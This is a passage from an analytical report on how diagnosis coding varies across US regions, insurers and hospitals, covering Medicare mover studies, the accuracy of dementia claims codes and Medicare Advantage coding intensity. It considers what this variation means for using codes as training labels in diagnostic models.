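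Regions in the Northeast and South generally coded more intensively than average, while those in the West and Midwest coded less intensively. Sicker regions also tended to code more intensively, so raw scores exaggerate real differences in health. This is why the gap between McAllen and El Paso shrinks after adjustment but doesn't disappear.

The most extreme factors are probably somewhat overstated, because chance errors help push a region to the top or bottom of a list of 306. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2014), the study's working-paper version, reported that some regions received more than 12,000 movers and one received only 135. Each factor applies to the whole risk score, so it may be wrong for any single disease, which matters when using it on a diagnostic model.

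### Whether the movers are a fair test

In a national survey that the economists analysed, people who moved in old age were more likely than others to be white, widowed and well educated. Such differences don't bias the regression as long as they stay constant, because the person term absorbs them. Any harm that moving itself does to people's health doesn't bias it either, provided that the harm is the same whichever regions people move between.

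Bias arises if people's health changes around the time they move and the change is related to where they go. A man with new heart trouble might move to Miami because it has many cardiologists, and his extra diagnoses would then count as an effect of Miami. Health problems or services made up 13% of the reasons movers gave in the survey, while being near children made up 31%. A decline in self-rated health did not predict a move. Finkelstein and colleagues also found no meaningful difference by destination in how recorded illness changed before the move. Some people surely move for treatment, but they would probably show signs of illness in the preceding years, and it would take many of them to produce half of the regional gap.

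Song's comparison is more vulnerable to this problem, at least in the most intensive fifth of regions. People who moved within that fifth had 0.96 recorded conditions before the move, while those who left for a less intensive region had 0.79. This initial difference makes the contrast between their later records less convincing. The groups leaving the lowest fifth were much better matched, at 0.59 and 0.55.

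Deaths are another possible source of bias. Song and colleagues excluded almost as many people for dying as they kept in the study. If intensive regions kept more very sick people alive, the survivors there would have more diagnoses because they really were sicker. The death rates give little sign of this. One year after the move, the relative risk of death was 0.94 for people who had moved to more intensive regions and for those who had moved to less intensive ones. After three years, moving to a more intensive region still showed no survival benefit. But equal risks of death don't prove that the same kinds of patients died, and the study can't show how coding differs for people in their last years of life.

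Finkelstein and colleagues kept people in the data until they died. When they left out everyone who died, the share of the regional difference in care use due to place fell from 53% to 47%. They didn't report the same check for diagnoses, but if the effect were similar, place would still explain a large part of the regional difference in diagnoses.

If a region's air, climate or quality of doctors changed people's health, the regression would also count that as a coding difference. But recorded illness jumped as soon as people moved and then changed little for up to nine years. Chronic diseases such as kidney failure take years to develop or improve, so such a quick jump suggests a difference in how doctors examine patients and fill in claims.

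The error can also run in the other direction. Some patients like to see doctors often, so they receive more diagnosis codes wherever they live. The regression attributes these extra codes to true illness, so the half of the gap that stays with people when they move partly reflects how often they seek care, not only their health.

### Better detection or fuller recording

The mover studies show that place affects the record, but they don't settle whether the extra diagnoses are correct. At least some of them probably are, because more tests will find more disease. Among people who left the least intensive fifth of regions in Song's study for a more intensive region, laboratory tests rose by 74.2% and imaging by 66.1%, compared with 23.7% and 24.1% among people who moved within that fifth. Song's team acknowledged that they couldn't be certain people with a new diagnosis had the disease.

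Finkelstein and colleagues argue that regional differences in recorded illness come more from how doctors record disease than from how much they detect. Suppose doctors in Miami find a woman's high blood pressure, which doctors in Minneapolis would have missed. If she later moves to Minneapolis, she will tell her new doctor about it, and the code should appear on her claims there too. If detection explained the differences, recorded illness should therefore rise when patients move to an intensive region but not fall when they move away from one. In their data, the rises and falls were about equally large, as one would expect if doctors in some regions write down more of what they already know.

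Song's figures fit this account less well. Moving to a higher fifth made diagnoses grow faster in every row of the table, but moving to a lower fifth had a weaker and less regular effect. In the middle fifth, diagnoses grew slightly faster among people who moved down than among those who moved within the fifth, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The two studies count conditions differently, and Song's groups are much smaller (2,205 people moved down from the middle fifth). The larger study deserves more weight on this point, but the contrast is a reason not to dismiss detection.

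Judging by the death rates that Welch's team found, the extra diagnoses tend to go to people at lower risk. These could be people with mild disease that doctors elsewhere miss or people who don't have the disease at all. None of these four studies compared codes with charts or laboratory results, so they can't give the sensitivity or specificity of codes in any region. This is their most serious limitation for a developer who uses the codes as labels, because they show how much the number of codes differs between regions but not which region's codes are more accurate.

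### The dispute over the Dartmouth findings

Song, Welch and Wennberg all worked at Dartmouth. As Sheiner (2014) summarizes it, Dartmouth researchers argued that differences in income, prices, demographics and health account for little of the regional variation in Medicare spending, that most of it reflects "practice styles", and that the extra spending doesn't improve the quality of care. The findings on coding support this argument because they suggest that patients in expensive regions are less sick than their records indicate.

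Critics replied that Dartmouth had underestimated the importance of patients' health. Stephen Zuckerman and colleagues published one such study in 2010, in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* as Song's. According to a summary by Healthcare Economist, a blog, they took account of age, sex, race, income, smoking, body weight, self-rated health, earlier diagnoses of diabetes and high blood pressure, and the local supply of medical resources. MDedge reported that spending was 52% higher in the most expensive fifth of regions than in the cheapest, and that these factors left up to 63% of the difference unexplained. Health and circumstances therefore mattered more than Dartmouth had allowed, but most of the gap could still come from the way doctors practise.

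Sheiner, an economist at the Brookings Institution, went further, comparing states instead of individuals and concluding that population characteristics could explain most of the variation. Brookings' *Overturning conventional wisdom on health care spending* gives her example of Mississippi, which has higher health spending and a less healthy population than Minnesota. In her view, the difference in spending probably reflects wider social problems and reveals little about how efficient Mississippi's doctors are. Frakt (2014) reviewed research that reached the opposite conclusion.

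State comparisons of this kind can't easily separate the effects of patients' health from those of doctors' practice. Mississippi differs from Minnesota in income, education, diet and much else, and its doctors may also practise differently. If poor health and intensive practice occur in the same states, the spending can be attributed to either one. Mover studies avoid this problem by following people who move between regions. Finkelstein and colleagues used this method and attributed 40% to 50% of the variation in the use of care to patients and the rest to places. They found a larger role for patients than the Dartmouth researchers proposed and a smaller one than Sheiner did.

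In the same working paper, economists measured how much of the gap in care between regions of above-median and below-median use was explained by health. With raw risk scores, health explained 44% of the gap. After they removed the place component from the scores, it explained 22%. With a count of 27 chronic conditions, the same correction reduced the share from 79% to 37%. Using uncorrected codes therefore roughly doubles the share of the gap attributed to illness.

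Reschovsky, Hadley and Romano (2013) challenged the coding findings most directly. They looked for bias from regional differences in doctors' diagnostic habits among 1.6 million Medicare beneficiaries in 60 communities and found no evidence of it. They also rejected the assumption that people close to death are equally sick everywhere. Healthcare Economist quotes their estimate that population health probably explains more than 75% to 85% of the variation in costs.

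Their point about people near death is a serious problem for the visit correction. If dying patients are sicker in Miami than in Minneapolis, the 58 visits in Miami are partly a response to illness, and the correction subtracts too much. It is a smaller problem for Song, who used end-of-life spending only to sort the regions and then compared movers with similar records. It doesn't affect the regression by Finkelstein and colleagues, which doesn't use measures of end-of-life care.

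Their failure to find any bias is harder to reconcile with the mover studies. Two research teams found that people's records changed when they moved, and in the larger study the change was immediate. If there were no bias, something else would have to explain that jump, and the obvious candidates, sicker movers and effects of place on health, fit the timing poorly. The evidence for regional coding differences is therefore stronger than the evidence against them, although their exact size is less certain than a figure such as 13% suggests.

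Part of the dispute was about policy and has little bearing on coding. Zuckerman told American Medical News (2013) that Medicare's financial incentives should focus on health systems, not localities. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, also recommended against paying by region in 2013, because doctors and hospitals within a region differ so much. That objection applies to the adjustment factors too, since a single number for Miami can be right on average but wrong for most of the city's hospitals.

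### The age of the data and evidence from other countries

All of these measurements are old. Song used claims from 1999 to 2006, Finkelstein and colleagues used claims from 1998 to 2008, and Welch and Wennberg both used data from 2007. Since then, American providers have moved to ICD-10-CM and electronic records, and private plans have doubled their share of Medicare. Each change could have altered coding in some regions more than in others. Menus in electronic records might have made coding habits more alike, while private plans have given doctors in some areas a new reason to code thoroughly.

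Regional patterns in the use of care were stable from the 1990s to 2008. Finkelstein and colleagues ranked the regions by how much care their patients used in 1998–2003 and again in 2004–2008, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.9. They cite earlier work that found similar stability since the early 1990s. Recorded illness depends heavily on contact with doctors, so its ranking was probably stable too. Miami therefore likely still codes more than St. Paul, but because this evidence ends in 2008 and measures care rather than coding, it does not show that the gap is still 26%. Anyone who needs a current factor would have to estimate it again from recent movers.

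Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Researchers have found regional variation in medical care in Britain and Canada, but they disagree about how large it is and how closely it resembles the Medicare pattern. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study of four British hospitals in which the Charlson index was inconsistently related to death rates, which could mean that the same codes stood for different degrees of illness. The German sepsis records and the comparison of Toronto with Stanford also show large differences between hospitals. These findings make it plausible that regions elsewhere differ in coding, but they don't separate the effects of place from differences between patients, as the American mover studies do. The size of the differences could also vary with how a country pays for care. England and the Netherlands use recorded diagnoses to distribute health funds, so their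 doctors and insurers may have some of the same reasons to code more.

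## Dementia as a test case

Regional factors such as Miami's 13% reduction cover many diseases, while dementia shows how much a single diagnosis can vary. Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life, and Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. Doctors often miss it or diagnose it late, which makes it an attractive target for diagnostic models but also makes its codes unreliable labels. Several long-running studies have tested older people's memory and linked the results to Medicare claims, so researchers can check the codes against the test results.

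### New diagnoses in 306 regions

*Regional variation in diagnostic intensity of dementia among older U.S. adults* (Bynum, Benloucif and colleagues, 2024) covers 4.8 million people in fee-for-service Medicare. In 2019, 143,029 of them, or about 3 per 100, received a first dementia diagnosis. The rate ranged from 1.7 to 5.4 per 100 across hospital referral regions.

Some of this threefold range reflects real differences in disease. To remove that part, the team predicted how many new diagnoses each region should have, given its residents' age and race or ethnicity and the shares who had little schooling, smoked, or had obesity or diabetes. The prediction also took account of how intensively the region's doctors diagnosed chronic diseases in general. The team then compared the actual number of new diagnoses with the predicted one. MDedge's *Wide Regional Variation in Dementia Risk Across the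 United States* gives the measure as observed over expected cases, so a value above 1 means more diagnoses than predicted. (The study's abstract lists the two numbers in the opposite order, which is confusing.)

The ratio ranged from 0.69 to 1.47. Gavin's *Same person. Different place. Twice the odds of a dementia diagnosis*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, gives a slightly narrower range, perhaps because it refers to predictions for individuals. It reports that people were 28% less likely than the national average to receive a diagnosis in the lowest-intensity regions and 36% more likely in the highest-intensity regions. Suppose 1,000 people have an average risk, so that 30 of them should receive a diagnosis within a year. About 22 would receive one in a lowest-intensity region and 41 in a highest-intensity region. A model calibrated to the national average would predict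 30 in both.

Chance can't explain most of this. The average region had about 470 new diagnoses, so random variation would typically move its ratio by only about 5%, though by more in small regions.

The adjustments are a bigger source of doubt, and they could err in either direction. MDedge lists coarse measures of risk among the study's limitations, so some real differences in disease probably remain in the ratio. But adjusting for general diagnostic intensity removes part of the coding effect. A region whose doctors record every disease 20% more often than average could have a dementia ratio of 1, even though its residents receive more dementia codes than equally healthy people elsewhere. A model trained on claims would be exposed to the whole difference, including the part the ratio leaves out.

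Before adjustment, diagnosed dementia was most common in the South. After adjustment, rates there were no longer uniformly high. Southerners do seem to have more dementia, though. *The role of educational attainment and quality in U.S. regional variation*, which used survey data instead of diagnosis codes, found a prevalence of 9% among older adults in the South and 7% in the other three regions.

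Diagnostic intensity varied most among Black people, Hispanic people and people aged 66 to 74. Some of the extra variation is probably due to chance, because many regions have few people in these groups. But dementia in the youngest group is more often at an early stage, when a diagnosis depends more on whether anyone looks for it. A model for detecting dementia early would therefore have the least consistent training labels for some of the people it is most meant to help.

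Gavin mentions several possible causes, including how often doctors screen for memory problems, how many specialists are available, and whether patients bring up their symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctors overdiagnose dementia in high-intensity regions or underdiagnose it in low-intensity ones.

England has a narrower range. *A national survey of dementia diagnosis and care in English memory services* reports diagnosis rates (recorded cases as a share of estimated cases) from 61.2% in the South West to 70.3% in the North West. But England has only seven of these regions, and averages over such large areas hide local differences that 306 smaller ones would reveal.

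### Which dementia codes patients receive

A model may also have to predict the type of dementia. *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia* (Spoto, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined the hospital claims of 1,827,468 fee-for-service patients who had at least one stay with a dementia code between 2016 and 2018. The study shows which codes patients receive once they have a diagnosis, but it can't show how often doctors diagnose dementia because everyone in the data already had a dementia code.

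The team sorted 17 codes into five groups: Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia (caused by damaged blood vessels), Pick's disease, other neurocognitive disorders and non-specific dementia. Nationally, 51.9% of patients had an Alzheimer's code, but the share ranged from 42.1% to 59.3% between states. The share with a vascular dementia code ranged from 6.4% to 15.8%. These gaps are too wide to be due to chance, since even a state with 3,000 patients would have a margin of error of about two percentage points on its Alzheimer's share. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in disease, because strokes cause vascular dementia and are more common in some states than in others.

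Spoto and colleagues also compared the order in which codes appeared:

1. They listed each patient's dementia codes in order of time.
2. For each pair of code groups, they calculated how strongly one went with the other, both when the codes appeared together and when they appeared up to three months or longer apart.
3. They arranged these correlations in a matrix for each state and county, and in another for the whole country.
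4. They compared each local matrix with the national one by a method called random skewers. It multiplies both matrices by the same random vectors and checks whether the results point in the same direction. A score of 1 means that they always do.

Florida scored 1.00, and Alabama and Mississippi scored 0.99. The lowest scores were 0.86 in South Dakota, 0.84 in Utah and 0.77 in Montana. Scores varied even more between counties. A regression on counties' schooling, unemployment, rurality and the make-up of their dementia patients explained 38% of this variation. It also included a separate term for each state, so the county characteristics alone may explain less. A county with ten percentage points more rural residents scored 0.019 lower on average, other things being equal. Counties with larger shares of Black or Hispanic patients also tended to score lower.

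Spoto and colleagues interpret divergence from the national pattern as "diagnostic signal decay", a gradual loss of clinical meaning as information passes through the healthcare system. Some of them have since proposed a Signal Fidelity Index to correct models for this decay.

### Does divergence mean lost information?

A high score means that a state's codes follow one another in the same pattern as they do nationally, whether or not they are correct. Non-specific codes dominate the national pattern, although the researchers regard them as a loss of detail. If specialists in one county gave every patient a precise and correct diagnosis, the county would differ from the national pattern and appear to have poor data. Florida has so many older patients that it helps set the national pattern it is compared with. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), MGH CLAI's summary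 of the work, uses a rural health system in Mississippi as its example of a place where codes carry less information, but Mississippi as a whole has one of the highest scores.

Small samples would also lower the scores, even if coding were identical everywhere. *EvolQG*, which describes software for comparing such matrices in biology, explains that two samples from the same population never match perfectly because each matrix is estimated with error. In simulations reported in *A simple procedure for the comparison of covariance matrices*, the random skewers method wrongly found a difference between two samples from the same population about 11% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

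Montana, Utah and South Dakota all have few older residents. Small samples are a much worse problem for counties, since Spoto's map includes some with as few as 11 patients. At the national rate, only about one of those 11 would have a vascular code, so any correlation involving vascular dementia would be almost entirely due to chance. Rural counties tend to have the fewest patients, so noise alone could make rural coding look unusual. When the team repeated the regression with 17 separate codes instead of five groups, which left fewer patients per code, the rural coefficient grew from −0.19 to −0.25. Either noise or real differences hidden by the grouping would have this effect. To test for noise, researchers could draw random samples of Florida's patients, each as small as Montana's, and see how far their scores fall below 1.

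Spoto's team also found that patients with an Alzheimer's code tended to receive non-specific codes later, and took this as a sign of decay over time. The way the team grouped the codes may partly explain this pattern. American coders normally use two codes for dementia caused by Alzheimer's, G30 for the disease and F02 for the resulting dementia. The team counted F02 codes as non-specific, so a patient with a complete and correct record would have codes in both groups.

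Hospital claims are a weak source for identifying dementia. For *Evaluation of Claims-Based Ascertainment of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Festa, Price and colleagues, 2022), three clinicians reviewed the records of patients in a Massachusetts health system. Of the people whose dementia codes came only from hospital stays, 69% did not have dementia, compared with 23% of those with codes from at least two kinds of setting, such as a hospital and a doctor's office. The error rate is probably lower for Spoto's 17 codes, because Festa's list was broader and included delirium, a temporary confusion that often affects older people in hospital. Many of Spoto's patients would also have had dementia codes from other settings.

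Spoto's team left out everyone who changed postal code during the study. This may have excluded many typical patients, because *Patterns of Migration Following Dementia Diagnosis* found that 22% of people moved to another county within four years of diagnosis.

The differences between states in Alzheimer's and vascular codes are therefore more convincing than the similarity scores. If an area has enough patients, a developer could still use a low score as a sign that local records differ from national training data, but not to determine which records are more accurate.

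### Claims compared with cognitive tests

Checking which records are right requires testing people directly. *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues, 2026) linked claims from 2016 to 2018 with the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey that tests respondents' memory and thinking. The survey doesn't include a full medical examination, so the researchers estimated who had dementia using an algorithm based on test results, health and demographic details. *Performance of Claims-based Dementia Algorithms in Medicare Fee-for-service and Medicare Advantage Populations* (Wu, Park and colleagues, 2025) used another national survey in a similar way.

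Two other studies assessed fewer people more closely. *Identification of Dementia in Recent Medicare Claims Data* (2022) compared claims with annual clinical evaluations at the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago. *Characterizing performance gaps of a code-based dementia algorithm* used the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, with codes and prescriptions from medical records instead of claims.

| Study | How researchers identified dementia | Sensitivity of codes | Specificity of codes |
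|---|---|---|---|
| Gianattasio and colleagues | Survey tests and an algorithm | 50% | 97% |
| Wu and colleagues | Survey classification | 24–49% | Above 97.9% |
| *Identification of Dementia in Recent Medicare Claims Data* | Annual clinical evaluation | 79% | 88% |
| *Characterizing performance gaps of a code-based dementia algorithm* | Regular follow-up assessment | 70% | 95% |

In Gianattasio's data, about 120 of every 1,000 people had dementia. Claims identified 60 of them, along with 27 people who didn't have it. In the Chicago data, 136 of 1,054 people had dementia, but claims indicated that 217 did, and the evaluations confirmed only half of those. Claims therefore undercounted people with dementia in the first study and overcounted them in the second.

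Much of this disagreement must come from the participants and the reference tests. The same Bynum claims algorithm had a sensitivity of 79% in the Chicago study but only 24% to 36% in the national survey Wu's team used. Wu's participants all lived in the community, so the sample left out nursing-home residents with advanced and obvious dementia. People who join a study with yearly memory evaluations may also be more likely to raise problems with their own doctors. Gianattasio's algorithm tends to overcount people with dementia, so the true sensitivity in that study is probably above 50%.

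Dementia labels also depend on the definition used. *Changes in Medicare's Chronic Condition Files and Disparities in Dementia Identification* (2025) describes how Medicare tightened its standard definition for researchers from one outpatient claim within three years to two within two years. Someone who rarely sees a doctor could meet the old definition but not the new one with the same claims.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether such labels are good enough. *Evaluating linked ICD-10 Medicare claims data* (Bhattacharyya, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tested six definitions of dementia on the Chicago cohorts and found that they were 87% to 90% accurate. But only 9.3% of the observations involved dementia, so labeling every observation as dementia-free would have been 90.7% accurate.

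The errors also vary with the severity of impairment. In the 2022 Chicago study, people whose dementia was missing from their claims scored an average of 22.0 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, compared with 15.4 for those whose claims included it. Of the people with an incorrect dementia diagnosis in their claims, 72% had mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia. A model trained on such labels would learn mostly from advanced cases and classify many milder ones as healthy.

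Gianattasio's results also suggest that non-specific codes are still informative. Among people whose only dementia codes were for unspecified dementia, 59% had dementia according to the survey. Among people who had only codes that point to a cause, such as Alzheimer's, the figure was 53%. The difference is within the margin of error and gives no reason to think that an unspecified code is weaker evidence of dementia. An unspecified code does leave out the cause, which matters when a model has to distinguish Alzheimer's from other types.

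### How many cases claims miss in each region

Gianattasio and colleagues also estimated how accurate the codes are in each of the nine US census divisions, which the mover studies did not do. Sensitivity was 60% in the East South Central division (Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee) and 56% in the Middle Atlantic, but 43% in the West North Central and 36% in the Pacific. If 12% of people had dementia in every division and specificity were 97% throughout, the coded rate would still be about 40% higher in the East South Central (9.8%) than in the Pacific (7.0%).

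Specificity ranged only from 94% to 98%, but the difference matters just as much because most people don't have dementia. At the same prevalence, a specificity of 94% adds about 53 false cases per 1,000 people, and 98% adds about 18.

These estimates are rough. The East South Central figure is based on roughly 500 respondents, about 60 of whom had dementia, and the differences in sensitivity between divisions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The estimates also seem to conflict with one of Bynum's results. Axios' *San Diego has a higher-than-expected Alzheimer's diagnosis rate* (2024) reports that Southern California had more diagnoses than its population's risk would predict, although it is in the Pacific division, where claims missed the most cases. Both findings could be right, since the division also includes northern California, Oregon, Washington,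 Alaska and Hawaii, and some of Southern California's extra diagnoses could be false.

Lower sensitivity in one area can hide a real difference in disease. Wing, Rajczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of outcome misclassification in Medicare claims on geographic differences*, simulated this for Central Appalachia, a poor and largely rural area where they suspected that many cases go undiagnosed. If sensitivity were more than 10% to 20% lower in Appalachian counties than in neighbouring ones, true dementia prevalence would be 14% to 35% higher there, depending on the scenario. They assumed the lower sensitivity rather than measuring it. In Gianattasio's national data, sensitivity was 48% in rural areas and 51% in urban ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

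A developer would need much more data than Gianattasio's to correct dementia labels by hospital referral region. If the 7,901 respondents were spread evenly over the 306 regions, each region would have about 26, only three of them with dementia.

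## Differences between insurers, between hospitals and over time

People can gain diagnoses by changing insurer, without moving. When someone switches from traditional fee-for-service Medicare to a private plan, their health stays the same, and perhaps their doctors do too, but their insurer now earns more for many of the conditions on their record. Geruso and Layton, whose research MedPAC cites, found that risk scores grew about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined a private plan, and about 2% faster in the second. The first-year difference is about as large as the effect of moving from a typical below-median region to a typical above-median one.

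### How MedPAC estimates the gap

MedPAC estimates that private-plan risk scores in 2024 were about 14% higher than those of similar people in fee-for-service Medicare, and it projects a gap of about 10% for 2026. Nobody can observe what a member's score would have been under the other kind of insurance. MedPAC infers it from facts that coding can't change:

1. It takes the average risk score of private-plan members whose scores use diagnoses (1.186 in 2024) and divides it by the fee-for-service average (1.028). The ratio is 1.153.
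2. It fits a second model that predicts spending only from age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and residence in an institution. The averages are now 1.004 and 1.005, a ratio of 0.999, so on these facts the two groups should cost the same.
3. It divides the first ratio by the second, which gives 1.154, or 15.4% more than demographics would predict.
4. It averages in new members, whose scores don't yet use diagnoses and so can't reflect coding. This lowers the gap to 14.7%.

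People with kidney failure, whom MedPAC assesses separately, bring the overall figure down to about 14%.

The method assumes that people who match on these demographic facts are equally sick on average, whichever insurance they choose. If private-plan members are actually sicker, the estimate is too high, and if they are healthier, it is too low. When MedPAC added race and the original reason for joining Medicare to the second model, the results changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that leaving out those two variables matters little, but it can't rule out differences in health that no demographic variable reflects.

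Laboratory results are a more direct check on whether private-plan members are sicker. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory data and medical records. It found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private-plan members than in fee-for-service Medicare. Yet Kronick and colleagues found obesity coded 96% more often, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often, in the data that insurers submit for payment than in fee-for-service claims. Sicker members can't easily explain such large gaps when the measurements show no difference. Diabetes was an exception because it was more common in private plans, so some of the extra codes record extra disease.

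Researchers using other methods have generally found somewhat larger gaps than MedPAC. For example, Jacobs and Layton followed people who switched from fee-for-service Medicare to private plans, much as the mover studies followed people between regions, and estimated the gap at 18.6% in 2021.

### The lower estimate from CMS officials

In January 2026, CMS officials Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp published a figure that looks far smaller. *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage* estimated that private plans' extra coding would raise their payments by 1.5% to 2.0%. According to the podcast Health Affairs This Week (2026), the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board took this as proof that MedPAC had exaggerated, and called for an end to MedPAC's funding.

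Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities. The officials' figure is the gap after CMS deducts its standard 5.9% from every private-plan score, while MedPAC's 10% is the gap before that deduction. After the deduction, MedPAC's projection for 2026 is about 4%. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) explains that both estimates use MedPAC's demographic method but refer to different years. The officials used 2022 records to estimate how large the gap would have been under V28, the payment model that CMS began to phase in two years later. MedPAC projected the gap to 2026, allowing for growth.

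The figures are easier to compare without the 5.9% deduction, which makes the officials' 1.5% to 2.0% about 8%. MedPAC also calculated what the 2024 gap would have been with V28 fully in force, and that figure falls between the other two.

| Estimate, with V28 fully in force | Gap before the 5.9% deduction | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| CMS officials, 2022 | about 8% | 1.5–2.0% |
| MedPAC, 2024 | about 9% | about 3% |
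| MedPAC, 2026 (projected) | about 10% | about 4% |

The numbers look like one slowly growing gap measured at three dates. It is uncertain how insurers will respond to V28. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, point out that the officials assumed no response, so their figure probably overstates the new model's effect. MedPAC's projection doesn't explicitly account for a response either. The gap grew unusually fast between 2014 and 2015, when CMS was phasing in an earlier model that also dropped heavily coded diagnoses.

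In the first results, V28 made the 2024 gap 8.8 percentage points smaller than it was under the old model, compared with the 6.9 points MedPAC had predicted. But scores for 2024 use diagnoses from 2023, before any payment depended on V28, so they are weak evidence of how insurers adapt. MedPAC's estimates are still disputed, and its chair, Amol Navathe, defended them at an insurers' lobby event in September 2026 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

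### Chart reviews and home assessments

Private insurers can add diagnoses in two ways that fee-for-service Medicare doesn't use. In a *chart review*, the insurer or a contractor searches a member's medical records for conditions missing from the member's claims, and sends the codes to CMS. In a *health risk assessment*, a clinician, often a nurse visiting the member at home, asks about the member's health, checks their medicines and may do simple tests. Either method can find a disease that the member's doctor knows about but didn't bill for, or produce a code for a condition that nobody goes on to treat.

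Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation that favours tighter payment rules, cites a MedPAC finding that chart reviews and health risk assessments account for about half of the coding gap and are a main reason why coding differs between plans. KFF reports that chart reviews raise the payment for about one member in six. According to CAHPR (2025), a research centre at Brown University, 44.4% of members had at least one health risk assessment, and the assessments raised risk scores by an average of 12.8%. That average probably covers only the members who had an assessment, since otherwise assessments alone would explain most of the gap.

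Chart reviews can add diagnosis codes without the other claims that usually accompany them. A cardiologist's heart-failure code, for example, usually comes with claims for a scan, a prescription and a follow-up visit. A model trained on fee-for-service claims has learned these patterns and could easily misread a diagnosis that appears alone. If the code is used as the label rather than as an input, the model may be trained to predict whether an insurer will search a patient's chart.

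### Insurers compared with one another

The gap averages 14% but varies widely between insurers. MedPAC counted eight organisations whose scores in 2024 were more than 20% above fee-for-service levels. In contrast, 16% of members belonged to plans that coded too lightly to offset the 5.9% deduction.

The spread already existed in 2014. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) used data from that year and estimated excess coding of 3.4% to 12.7% for the eight largest insurers, and of 1.1% to 22.2% for the 20 largest contracts. (A contract is an insurer's agreement with Medicare and can cover several plans.) The same person would therefore score about 21% higher under the heaviest-coding of those contracts than under the lightest, which is nearly as large as the 26% difference between St. Paul and Miami.

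Extra revenue from coding is also unevenly spread across insurers. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimated it at $33 billion in 2021 and attributed 42% to UnitedHealth. Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals and clinics, coded only slightly more than traditional Medicare, but in the 2014 data, plans owned by healthcare providers tended to code more heavily than others.

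*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) uses causal inference to rank plans so that auditors know which to examine first. It models each plan as choosing how far to distort its records in exchange for payment, with a single number for its tendency to do so. The paper shows that an analyst can't determine this number from the data but can rank the plans by it. The analyst treats membership of each plan like a medical treatment, estimates how many people would have a given diagnosis if the same patients belonged to plan A, then to plan B and so on, and ranks the plans by the results.

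Suppose two plans have 1,000 members each, with the same mix of ages and medical histories. Plan A reports kidney disease in 150 of them and plan B in 100. The method ranks plan A as upcoding more because it attributes all the difference that remains after adjusting for patients' characteristics to upcoding. But plan A might have tested more people, or plan B might have missed 50 real cases. The method ranks coding intensity correctly if the adjustment for health is good enough. It ranks upcoding correctly only if upcoding explains all the remaining difference, which the evidence on fuller recording gives good reason to doubt.

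*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ranks Medicare Advantage contracts to help direct audits, and calls what it measures coding intensity. That seems the better term, since an audit can then establish whether the records support the codes. Another approach is to estimate when new diagnoses first appear. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) proposes estimators that allow for unreliable reporting, but tests them only on simulated data.

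### The same patients before and after joining Medicare

Insurance also affects what hospitals record. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) followed people in Florida who had a hospital stay at age 62 to 64, with other insurance or none, and another at 65 to 67 under Medicare. Most Americans join Medicare at 65 because of their age rather than a change in their health, so enrollment at that age is a natural experiment. The researchers counted the diagnoses recorded for each stay from 2016 to 2018 and adjusted for age and the number of previous visits.

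| Insurance before 65 | Patients | Average diagnoses per stay | Extra diagnoses under Medicare (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 6,014 | 14.3 | 0.8 (0.4–1.2) |
| Medicaid | 2,680 | 15.6 | 1.0 (0.5–1.5) |
| None (self-pay) | 1,289 | 13.7 | 2.0 (1.2–2.8) |

Of the three increases, the one among people with commercial insurance is the most likely to be a coding effect, because their ten most common main reasons for admission were the same at 64 and at 65. Among people who had paid for their own care, only six of the ten matched, and gaining insurance probably let some of them see doctors who found untreated disease. Age and repeated stays may still explain part of the increase in all three groups, because diagnoses accumulate with each admission and the adjustment may not fully remove that effect.

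For people with commercial insurance, the extra codes did not significantly raise a standard index of coexisting diseases, so many of them may have been for conditions that the index leaves out. The change would affect the inputs of a model that uses the total number of diagnoses, but might not affect those of a model that uses only the diseases in the index.

When the researchers looked separately at people who moved from commercial insurance to a private Medicare plan, they didn't find the increase. MedPAC's estimates might suggest the opposite, but hospitals and insurers have different incentives. Fee-for-service Medicare pays hospitals more for some additional diagnoses, while private plans negotiate their own terms, and not all of them pay more for those diagnoses. Medicare also publishes hospitals' death and readmission rates, which it adjusts for recorded illness and calculates from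 fee-for-service patients only. Hospitals therefore have more reason to code thoroughly for those patients, while private insurers look for extra diagnoses mainly outside the hospital. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the Florida comparison of the two kinds of Medicare was indirect. If it is right, a model moved from fee-for-service patients to private-plan members could receive fewer codes from hospitals and more from other settings.

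The hospital seems to affect the number of recorded diagnoses at least as much as insurance does. The Florida article cites a study of Medicaid patients who stayed first at a hospital with few privately insured patients and later at one with many. They had 1.4 more diagnoses recorded at the second hospital. Another study it cites looked at critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural and have less to gain from thorough coding. They recorded 3.0 fewer diagnoses than other hospitals for patients with common reasons for admission, a gap large enough to affect comparisons of risk-adjusted death rates between the two groups.

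### Breaks in the data over time

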